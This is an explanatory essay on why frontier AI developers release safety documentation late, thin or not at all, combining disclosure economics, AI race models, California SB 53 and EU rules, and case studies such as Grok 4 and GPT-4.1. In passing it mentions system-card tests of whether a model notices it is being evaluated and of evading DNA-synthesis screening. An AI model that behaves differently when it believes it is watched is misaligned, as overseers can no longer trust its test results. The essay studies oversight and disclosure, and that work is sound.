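# Why AI developers publish safety documentation late, thin or not at all

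## What safety documentation is and the three ways it falls short

Safety documentation is what an AI developer publishes about a model's dangers, the tests it ran on the model and the safeguards it applied. The main document is the system card, a report published with a model's release that covers the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are all frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability), have published documentation for recent models. Some frontier developers' reports come out after the model is in use, some contain very little, and some models never get a report. The reasons for these failures matter because more staff or longer testing would address haste but do little about concealment.

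The system card developed from the model card, a standard description of a single trained model that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalizing the system card, on the argument that risk arises at every stage from data to model to product, so describing the model alone misses part of it. For example, giving a chatbot a web browser can make new harms possible, while filtering its answers can block harm the model would otherwise do. Some developers still call their system cards "model cards".

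The table of contents of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* illustrates the range of topics safety documentation can cover. Around page 98, the card begins describing experiments on whether the model notices it is being tested, and what changes when researchers suppress that awareness. Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons start on page 125 and include long virology tasks and a test of evading the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. These are dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could give serious help with an attack.

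Anthropic reports those tests under the heading "RSP evaluations", after its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy is a safety framework, meaning a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A framework usually contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which it requires stronger safeguards or other action. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to have such frameworks and ties their thresholds to "catastrophic risk", roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. If a test result in a system card puts the model over a threshold, the company has committed itself to extra work, and readers can hold it to that.

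### Who produces the card, and when

A card of this breadth draws on the staff who run the tests, the engineers who build the safeguards, the security team, any outside testers and the lawyers who read the draft. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance with the EU AI Act, sets out in some detail who should be responsible for what. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, executives such as the head of research or head of product are responsible for a model's risks. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how the company assesses those risks. That executive must not also run research or product, so the person checking the assessment is not the one who wants the model released. A board committee oversees both.

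The order of the work delays the writing until near the end. Under the same chapter, a developer identifies the risks, analyzes them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Each round may change the model, so results from an early version may not hold for the one that customers receive. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting tests of AI models, includes a question about whether the reported results came from a version other than the released one. A careful author waits for results on the final version, which exists only shortly before launch. Lawyers can check the text only once it is written, and they have good reason to check it because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

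The European Code evidently makes allowance for developers who are short of time before a release. It calls for a Model Report, a long document for the regulator, by the time the model goes on the market, but allows delivery up to 15 business days later if the regulator believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must still hand over an interim report at once, with its reasons for going ahead with the release.

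### Late, thin and skipped

Documentation is late when the developer publishes it after the model's public release. The documentation lag is the number of days from the release until the developer publishes the system card. If a company releases a model on March 1 and publishes the card on March 29, the lag is 28 days.

Thin documentation exists but doesn't tell readers enough to judge the dangers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that, across 100 model cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time and safety-critical ones often less than half the time. A sample that large probably extends well beyond the frontier developers, and counting headings doesn't measure the quality of the text under them. Documentation can also cover a topic but say little about it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain that public information rarely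 gives the precise conditions of a test or lets outsiders see whether its conclusions generalize.

Documentation is skipped when a company releases a model and never publishes a card for it. This could happen if the company treated a new version as a minor update and let the old card cover both. California's SB 53 addresses this case by applying the duty to publish to any "substantially modified version" of a model. Large developers still decide for themselves which modifications are substantial, though they must describe in their frameworks how they decide.

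These failures are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Until a late card appears, nobody outside the company can tell it from a skipped one. A team with a fixed launch date and unfinished tests can publish a thin card on launch day or a full one later, and ranking developers by lag alone favors the thin card. People can also disagree about when the lag starts. SB 53 counts from when a developer makes a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation, and that can be well before a public launch. A company that uses a powerful model only internally has no lag, whatever the risks of that use.

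### The decision in four quantities

It helps to set out the developer's choice as a sum. Let C be the cost of producing the document, W the cost of waiting for it before launch, R the cost of what it reveals, and G the gain from publishing it. A company that looks only to its own interest publishes a full card on launch day if

G > C + W + R

and if no cheaper option leaves it better off.

The cost of safety documentation is mostly labor. In *System Card*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 ran to 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Page counts are a crude guide to cost because much of the expense is in the tests, and a company that would have run them anyway pays only for the writing.

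W is what the company loses by holding back a finished model: sales, attention and perhaps customers who sign with a rival. R is the harm that can follow once others read the card. Rivals may learn something useful, a plaintiff's lawyer may find an admission, an attacker may find a method, and reporting that the model crossed a threshold may oblige the company to add safeguards that slow or restrict its product.

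G is the value to the company of being trusted by customers, insurers, governments and its own staff. It excludes benefits to anyone else. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. Most of the benefit of greater accountability and competition goes to people other than the developer that publishes, so producing a card may not be worthwhile for the company even when it would be for the public.

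Each of the three failures makes the sum smaller in a different way. Publishing a card late removes W and keeps C and most of R, but it loses some of G because customers who wanted the information have already chosen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will earn $3 million a day and that a complete card needs ten more days. Waiting then costs at most $30 million, and less if some customers simply buy ten days later. If having the card on launch day rather than afterwards is worth less to the company than that, it launches first and publishes later. A thin card saves part of C and R, and often W too. Publishing no card avoids W, C and R but loses G. A legal duty to publish changes the comparison by adding a penalty for not publishing.

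The four quantities affect different people in a company, but the sum treats the company as a single decision-maker. A product manager feels W every day. The legal department may face the consequences of an awkward admission two years later, and a good card may benefit a sales team that had no part in writing it. Documentation can therefore come out late without anybody having weighed the four quantities and chosen to delay it.

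### What developers must publish

Until recently, safety documentation was voluntary. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments the White House obtained in 2023 and found them particularly weak on third-party reporting and on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it current, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* sets out. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess risks, which they can do by following the Code and giving the EU's AI Office a Model Report. California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. A developer with more than $500 million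 in annual revenue must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A system card with this content satisfies the law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same publication duty with the same timing, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

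These laws address the three failures unequally. Both state laws prohibit late or missing documentation for the models they cover, but they require only summaries, so a fairly thin card can comply. In Europe, developers give the regulator the full Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires it. Under the European Commission's chapter, they publish a shortened version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A document that appears to be missing may therefore have been submitted to the regulator but not published.

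### Why motive is hard to establish

A system card for a highly capable model may lack a page on biological weapons for any of several reasons. The testers may have run out of time before launch and left the page as a half-finished draft. The company may have good results but fear that publishing its methods would help a rival. A lawyer may have advised against putting a worrying score in writing because a plaintiff could later quote it. The staff may have judged that describing what the model could do, and how they got it to do it, would give attackers instructions. Or nobody may have run the test.

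Some of these reasons are respectable. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety and security are "legitimately confidential", but they also point out that outsiders cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Both points can apply to the same card. A company can also easily have more than one motive. If it is short of time and nervous about lawsuits, it has two reasons to leave a page out and needs to give only the one that sounds better.

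One way to improve documentation is to ask developers why they left information out. The template in *Evaluation Cards* includes a question about which legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited publication. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring developers to describe and justify their redactions. They may redact text only to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Fear of a lawsuit and lack of time are not permitted grounds, so a company with either motive has an incentive to describe it as something else. The rule also covers only text that a developer wrote and then removed, not tests that nobody ran.

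In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees offered a general explanation in an open letter, which the California State Assembly quoted in its analysis of SB 1047, an earlier bill. They wrote that companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and "weak obligations" to share what they know about the risks. The signatories had seen a company from the inside, but financial incentives could work through haste, secrecy or legal caution, and they did not specify which.

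Other kinds of evidence also have limits. Economists can work out what a profit-seeking company would do under stated assumptions, but not show that a particular company reasoned that way. Dates are hard to dispute, but they don't show whether an overworked team or a cautious lawyer caused a 28-day lag. Staff and outside testers can name a cause, but those who speak publicly are self-selected and may not have been present for the decision. A company's own statements give the reasons it is willing to state publicly. In a court filing, it has more to lose by lying but also more to gain from a convenient account. Close reading of the cards shows what a developer included and left out, which only suggests its priorities. Interviews with buyers record what they believe would sway them, whereas an insurance contract or a fine attaches a sum of money to it. Medicine comes closest to an experiment,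 because lawmakers made companies legally responsible for reporting clinical trials and researchers could compare what companies did before and after. However, drug companies generally need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new drug, whereas the California, New York and EU rules described above ask AI developers for documents without making a launch wait for approval.

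## What the economics of disclosure predicts

A company's gain from publishing, G, depends largely on what customers conclude when it publishes nothing. G is large if they assume the worst about a model that has no system card, and small if they assume the model is about as safe as any other. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, mostly for consumer products and company shares, and one of their early results was that firms should hardly ever stay silent.

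### Why silence should unravel

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, and buyers know that he knows. He may say nothing, or something vague, but he may not lie. Suppose he labels a box "at least six apples". Buyers can work out that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box without a label is empty. The seller expects this, so he gives the true number. Economists call this result unraveling. All but the worst firms disclose, because buyers read silence as bad news. Paul Milgrom independently published the same result that year.

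Suppose many firms each sell a product with a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and buyers pay $1 for each point they expect. If nobody discloses, buyers expect 50 points and pay $50. Every firm above 50 then does better by publishing its score. Only firms between 0 and 50 stay silent, so buyers cut their offer to $25, and firms between 25 and 50 start publishing too. The price of a silent firm's product falls to $12.50, then $6.25, and so on toward zero.

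Smith gives a general proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. In the example, let t be the score at which a firm is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Publishing earns the firm t and staying silent earns it t/2, the average score of all the firms below t, so the two are equal only if t is zero.

The argument also covers thin documentation. Buyers in Grossman's model assume the poorest quality consistent with what the seller has said, so a seller gains no more from a vague statement than from admitting the worst quality it allows. If a card reported only that a model "did not cross the threshold", a reader following this rule would assume that the model came very close. The result does not require much competition, so it can still apply when there are few frontier developers. Grossman worked mainly with a monopolist whose customers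 buy once and never return, since that seller has the most to gain from misleading people.

The argument assumes that disclosure is free, that buyers can verify it, that they know the firm has the information, and that they are sceptical of silence. Many real firms stay silent, so at least one of these assumptions must often fail. The amount of silence depends on which one fails.

### Adding a cost

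Disclosure might cost a firm money because the information is valuable to others. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. The reduction is a proprietary cost when it comes from rivals learning something. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Smith sets out, adds a fixed cost of this kind to the unraveling argument.

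Take the same scores from 0 to 100 and let publishing cost $10. A firm with score t now earns t − 10 by publishing and still earns t/2 by staying silent. The threshold solves

t − 10 = t/2

which gives t = 20. A firm with a score of 40 publishes, because $30 beats the $10 that buyers pay for a silent firm's product. A firm with a score of 15 would clear only $5 by publishing, so it keeps quiet.

In this example, the threshold is always twice the cost. At a cost of $25, half the firms don't publish, and at $50 none do. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports Verrecchia's more general results that the threshold rises with the cost of disclosure and falls as the information becomes more precise. Withholding a precise result damages a firm more than withholding an imprecise one, so a developer with an ambiguous danger test can leave it out with less damage.

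A modest cost of disclosure keeps only a minority of firms silent. If publishing costs $10, four firms in five still do it, and buyers correctly infer that the rest have poor products. A developer that cites trade secrets to explain a missing card is in effect claiming that publishing would cost it a lot compared with what it would gain by proving its model safe. That may be true of a detailed account of how a safeguard works, but it is less plausible for a summary of test results.

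Rivals' likely reactions also affect what a firm discloses. According to Smith, firms willingly publish good news about their own progress, which tends to discourage competitors, but tend to hold back good news about demand for a product they all sell, which attracts competitors. This fits a card that reports many capability scores, although customers' interest in capabilities would explain that just as well. In a 1990 model by Wagenhofer, which Smith summarizes, another party can take an action that harms the firm, and is more likely to take it when the firm's news is good. In some equilibria, the firm then discloses only middling results. A dangerous-capability test is somewhat similar, because a high score can both impress customers and alarm regulators.

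Firms may also prefer silence even when disclosure is free. Hotz describes markets in which better information makes customers more responsive to price differences, so competing firms charge less and earn less. In such a market, even a maker of good products may decline to reveal their quality. In Verrecchia's model, where disclosure does cost money, it moves money between good firms and bad ones but leaves the average price at $50. Four firms in five spend $10 on publishing, so the average firm is $8 worse off than if nobody could publish. Smith notes that a firm would commit in advance never to disclose if it could. Developers could therefore share an interest in low documentation standards even if none of them has a bad result to hide.

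### Doubt about whether there is anything to disclose

Ronald Dye in 1985, and Jung and Kwon in 1988, relaxed a different assumption. In their models disclosure is free, but a firm may have no information and cannot prove when it has none. A firm with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one with no information.

Suppose half of all firms have tested their product and half have not, and outsiders can't tell which are which. The silent group contains every untested firm, with an average score of 50, plus the tested firms with scores below t, which average t/2. Weighting the two groups by size, using Smith's version of the formula, gives a threshold of

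t = (½ × 50 + ½ × t/100 × t/2) / (½ + ½ × t/100)

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, whose positive solution is about 41.4. Tested firms that score below this stay silent even though publishing would cost them nothing. Buyers pay about $41 for a silent firm's product, compared with $10 in the example with a disclosure cost. The concealing firms benefit, because their average score is only 21. Honest firms that never ran a test lose out, because they sell a product worth $50 on average for $41.

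The table repeats the calculation for different levels of doubt.

| Chance that a firm is untested | Score below which tested firms stay silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 5% |

Even if only one firm in ten is untested, almost a quarter of the tested firms can withhold their scores. But the threshold never reaches the average score of 50, so doubt about whether a firm has tested cannot alone explain silence from a developer with above-average results. When half the firms are untested, adding back the $10 cost raises the threshold to about 52, so slightly more than half of the tested firms stay silent.

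Which of the two models fits depends on whether outsiders know that a company has the information. Smith suggests that costs are the more likely explanation for silence when managers clearly have the information, and that doubt is the more likely one when investors cannot tell whether managers have it, as with clinical trial results. Frontier developers fall between these cases. Outsiders can assume that a large developer measured how well its model writes code before releasing it. They have much more trouble telling whether its staff also ran a long virology study, so the developer can more safely stay silent about that study.

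A safety framework can therefore be useful before it produces any results. If a developer publicly commits to running a named test before each release, readers who find no result for that test have reason to be suspicious. A list of the tests it ran, without scores, has the same effect. Both reduce readers' doubt about whether a developer that reports no results has any. The commitment works only if readers believe the developer kept it, since a developer short of time may have skipped the test.

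Managers often publish bad news voluntarily. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who estimated that these models cannot explain how often managers issue bad forecasts. This is probably because the models assume managers care only about today's price. Managers may also want a reputation for candor, or fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out later. A developer that releases several models a year and recruits staff who worry about safety has similar reasons to admit to a poor result.

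### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

In practice, a company decides whether to run a test, and disclosure rules affect what the test is worth to it. The models discussed so far leave out this decision and treat whether a firm has test results as a matter of chance.

In the earlier case, where half the firms are untested, buyers pay $41 for a silent firm's product. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that runs a test can publish a good score and withhold a bad one. It earns about $59 on average, so the test is worth about $17. If the law instead requires firms to publish whatever they find, a firm that tests earns its true score, which averages $50. A firm that doesn't test also earns $50, because buyers know that a silent firm that obeys the law has no result to hide, so the test is worth nothing. A firm facing a $10 testing bill would therefore run the test under voluntary disclosure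 but not under mandatory disclosure.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, call it paradoxical that a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. This may be because buyers interpret silence differently under the two rules. When testing is cheap and disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of having tested and failed, so the seller might as well test and publish. When the law requires sellers to disclose any test results, buyers can instead take silence to mean that the seller never tested.

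The example above exaggerates the effect. In the fuller model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), a test keeps some value under a duty to disclose, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. The value is still lower than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. Consumers hear bad news that firms would have withheld, but they lose good news from tests that firms no longer run. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for the public, depending on which effect is larger.

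But less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, separates information that only reveals a value in advance from information that can raise it. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. If a test only helps good firms charge more and makes bad firms charge less, society gains little from the resources spent on it. Dangerous-capability tests are surely more valuable, since a developer that finds a problem before launch can add safeguards, so discouraging them would do real harm. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds, however, that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate, and that voluntary disclosure does better under some conditions. AI developers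 probably do know more, because staff who have trained a model and used it for weeks will have a fair idea of what a formal test would find.

A government could require the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would be desirable if a government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough. American rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider, for example, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. A rule that required "a test for help with biological weapons" would leave an AI developer much more latitude, because it could choose easy questions or give the testers only two days. To enforce a duty to disclose, the state must also be able to find out, at least some of the time, whether a firm is withholding information.

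In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm regardless of how careful it was. Consumers expect full compensation, so they ignore information about risk. Under a negligence rule, firms take enough care to avoid paying, consumers bear the remaining harm, and the earlier analysis applies. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who owes damages if he withholds an estimate of what an asset is worth. Raising the damages, or the chance of catching him, made him disclose less often, possibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. Dye's seller is very different from an AI developer facing a state fine, but the result is a reason not to assume that harsher liability, or a safe harbor from it, will change disclosure in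 the direction lawmakers intend.

### Buyers who trust silence

Unraveling also requires buyers to assume the worst about a firm that says nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information before a receiver chose an action. Under the theory, receivers would treat silence as the worst possible news and senders would reveal nearly everything.

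Senders instead revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. The researchers also asked participants about their beliefs, and found that the amount senders withheld closely matched their expectations of what receivers would do. Those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of missing information, at least when they got no repeated feedback about their mistakes.

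In the running example, such trust keeps some firms silent even when disclosure is free and everyone knows that every firm has tested. Suppose one buyer in five naively values a silent firm's product at the overall average of 50, the other four reason correctly, and the price is the average of their valuations. The threshold below which firms stay silent rises from zero to about 17, almost as high as with a $10 disclosure cost. If half the buyers are naive, it rises to 33.

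A bank choosing an AI supplier has more at stake than players in a laboratory game, and it can employ people to ask why information is missing. But the condition about feedback is a reason for caution. Someone who buys a car with a hidden fault finds out when it breaks down, whereas a customer whose AI supplier said nothing about biological risks may never learn whether there was anything to report, because catastrophic misuse is rare and hard to trace to a particular model. Experience will therefore do little to correct any excessive trust.

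### Racing and the time for safety work

These models explain little about lateness, because they assume disclosure happens at the moment of sale and leave out the cost of waiting, W. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure to hurry, but it is about the risk of disaster rather than the publication of documents.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as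 a disaster.

Start with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to that team, so the expected gain is εse/µ. On the other side of the ledger, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when gain and loss are equal, which happens at

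s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. Halving the enmity among the five raises it to 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that sharing information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when capabilities are unknown and 67% when everyone can see them. Once capabilities are public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead. With full enmity, it chooses a safety level equal to that lead, so a team that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. System cards usually report capabilities alongside safety tests, so publishing one could reveal that a race is close. But when enmity is low and capability counts for little, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only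 its own.

The model has no variable for time, so applying it to testing requires assuming that safety work delays release. A lower s then means a shorter testing window, the time between testers getting access to an AI model and its release. Windows should shrink as rivals multiply or catch up, and a developer with a comfortable lead should give its testers longer. The pressure to cut documentation should be even greater. Teams in the model keep some safety because a disaster would hurt them too, but this gives them little reason to finish a system card, since a missing page does not itself cause a disaster. A hurried developer would presumably postpone the writing before it dropped the tests, so late cards should be more common than untested models.

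The model probably overstates the pressure, because it has one race and one winner. Commercial developers release AI models repeatedly and share the market, so a company that launches two weeks after a rival loses only some sales. If so, a fairly small benefit from publishing on time could change its behavior.

### How well system cards fit the assumptions

Producing a system card costs money, but labor costs hardly explain why a developer would leave out the score from a test it has already run. More likely, the developer fears what the score would reveal or runs short of time in the last days before launch.

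The theory's weakest assumption is that buyers can verify what sellers disclose. Grossman's buyer can open the box and count the apples. But a customer who reads that a model gives no serious help with a biological attack would need specialists to check the claim, and perhaps also a version of the model from which the developer has removed the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues' complaint about softened findings is in effect a complaint that this assumption fails. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague for anyone to verify. If careful and careless developers can publish equally reassuring cards, a card proves little and a missing card is much less informative. California's ban on materially false statements helps somewhat. Polinsky and Shavell mention a stronger remedy, in which a reputable independent body attests to the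 test results.

*Test Design* predicts that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail certification is likely to dominate the market. A card stating that a model stayed below every capability threshold is close to a pass/fail certificate, except that the developer usually sets the standard and judges whether the model meets it. *Test Design* also finds that a social planner could make the market better informed by raising the certification standard.

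When nobody can verify a product's quality, Grossman suggests that the seller can instead offer a warranty against an event everyone can observe, as a carmaker does when it promises to repair breakdowns. Rational buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty. Warranties could work for ordinary failures of an AI product, such as leaked customer data. They work badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and it may be impossible to prove which model contributed to an attack.

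Buyers have patchy knowledge of which tests a developer ran, and they know most where a safety framework or a law specifies the tests. Laboratory evidence casts doubt on whether buyers are sceptical when information is missing, and their scepticism also matters less here than it would for apples. In Grossman's model and in Polinsky and Shavell's, buyers pay less for a product they suspect is bad because they would suffer from it themselves. But most victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model are not the model's paying customers. A company that uses the model to draft contracts could assume the worst about a missing page on cyber risks and still have little reason to buy elsewhere.

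## Release dates set against documentation dates

In 2025, public complaints about missing safety documentation centered on four products: OpenAI's Deep Research and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The table lists each product's release date and the date of its system card, and includes two releases from 2026 for comparison.

| Model | Release | System card | Documentation lag | Developer's stated reason |
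|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days | More testing before wider access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | Between April 9 and 18, 2025 | 15 to 24 days | Model still experimental, report "forthcoming" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None | No card | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days | None given |
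| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | May 19, 2026 | May 2026 | At most 12 days | None needed |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 0 days | None needed |

The 2025 cases can't show how common late documentation was, because reporters chose them for their missing cards and rarely cover cards that arrive on time. Some of the dates are also approximate. For example, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found no card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 9, and Dataconomy (2025) described the published document on April 18.

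### Two cards that waited for a wider launch

OpenAI first offered Deep Research, a tool that searches the web for a user and writes up what it finds, to subscribers paying $200 a month. It published the tool's system card 23 days later. Deep Research runs on an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released when the tool launched. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI carried out safety tests, dangerous-capability tests and governance reviews before that first launch, then took time for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks" before offering the tool more widely.

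The wider launch came on the same day as the card. Willison (2025) noted on February 25 that OpenAI was giving access to its $20-a-month subscribers. An online petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, had already complained that OpenAI would commit to a card only for that stage. The timing therefore looks planned, because writers who had simply missed a deadline would have been unlikely to finish on the day access widened.

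OpenAI's staff may still have been short of time. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary that collected early reactions, notes that Deep Research came two days after another OpenAI model, o3-mini. But OpenAI says it had test results on the day Deep Research first launched. It could have published those results then and added later ones, as it did with some models in 2026.

Google also tied its documentation to a later stage of release. In late March 2025, it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as its most capable model. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune that staff had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published the report a week later. The model card it eventually published had six pages, and Google told Fortune that a more detailed technical report would follow once the final version of the model was fully available.

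The bad press may have hurried Google into publishing, or Google may have been about to publish anyway. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google's previous report on dangerous-capability tests dated from June 2024, for a model announced that February. That gap of about four months suggests a habit of publishing late more than a single rushed launch.

### How labels postpone or remove a card

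Google released that version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental". According to Dataconomy, Google publishes technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage. The label reasonably warns users to expect changes, but it also lets a company postpone documentation while the public is already using the model. The company decides when the stage ends, and if it replaces the model before then, the report never becomes due.

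The White House commitments of 2023, as Nolan and Kahn describe them, cover all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time, with no exception for experimental models. A developer could still argue that a model isn't powerful enough to count, and OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not release a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Google only postponed its report, on the grounds that its model was experimental.

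Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model depends on the measure. Willison (2025) reported in *GPT-4.1* that OpenAI's new models scored higher on coding benchmarks than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A model can lead at coding, a skill that matters for cyberattacks, while trailing in general ability. OpenAI first offered GPT-4.1 only through its API, the interface developers use to build on a model. It later added the model to ChatGPT, and its *Model Release Notes* record the model's retirement from there in February 2026. GPT-4.1 therefore reached a much larger public than it had when OpenAI decided against a system card.

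California's SB 53 makes the second label harder to use. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer cannot avoid the duty by calling a model something else. Outsiders will still struggle to check whether a model meets the threshold, because developers seldom publish that figure. The experimental label may remain more useful to developers. A company could claim that an experimental release falls under SB 53's exception for development and evaluation, though the claim would be weak for a model it advertises to the general public.

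Google's 2026 cards use another classification, which treats a new model as a member of a family. Future AGI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, dates the model's launch to May 19. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) came out the same month, so the report was prompt. However, its assessment of the model's dangers relies mainly on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier and larger model that reached none of Google's capability thresholds. Google judged that Gemini 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in the areas those thresholds cover. It ran additional tests only on cyber risks, because earlier models in the series had reached an alert level for them.

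That is less than Google published for Gemini 3 Pro, which had a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Using a larger model's results saves a lot of work and is reasonable if the larger model is more dangerous. But the gap between the models can close. In an August 2026 card for a set of audio models, Google DeepMind (2026) named Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as its most capable models and reported testing both.

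Gemini 3.5 Pro would have been the better comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google never launched it. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that the model was months behind schedule while Google worked on its coding performance. United Daily News reported in October 2026 that Google had shelved it.

### Grok 4: tests without a report

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. About a week later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that the company had published no card and had not answered questions about whether one existed. xAI had not joined the White House commitments. It had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and so had promised to be open about its risk assessments and their results. The Seoul text allows signatories to hold back details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive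 commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. xAI did not publicly invoke either exception.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, rejected the claim that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote on X that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. If he was right, xAI ran safety tests and did not publish them.

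At the time, nobody outside xAI could check the claim, and Hendrycks was connected to the company. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. In the models of Dye and of Jung and Kwon, a firm can stay silent without giving itself away because outsiders don't know whether it has anything to disclose. Hendrycks's statement removed that doubt, so customers who believed him should have become more suspicious of xAI's silence.

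xAI then published a model card dated August 20, 42 days after the launch, which included results from biological and cyber tests. Grok 4 was therefore a late case, though for six weeks it looked exactly like a skipped one. The card supports Hendrycks's statement that xAI ran such tests, but it doesn't establish that the company ran them before release.

### What a two-week delay costs

Developers are tempted to publish safety documentation late if a model stays ahead of its rivals for only a short time. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Capabilities Index. It counts 17 changes of lead on the index from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

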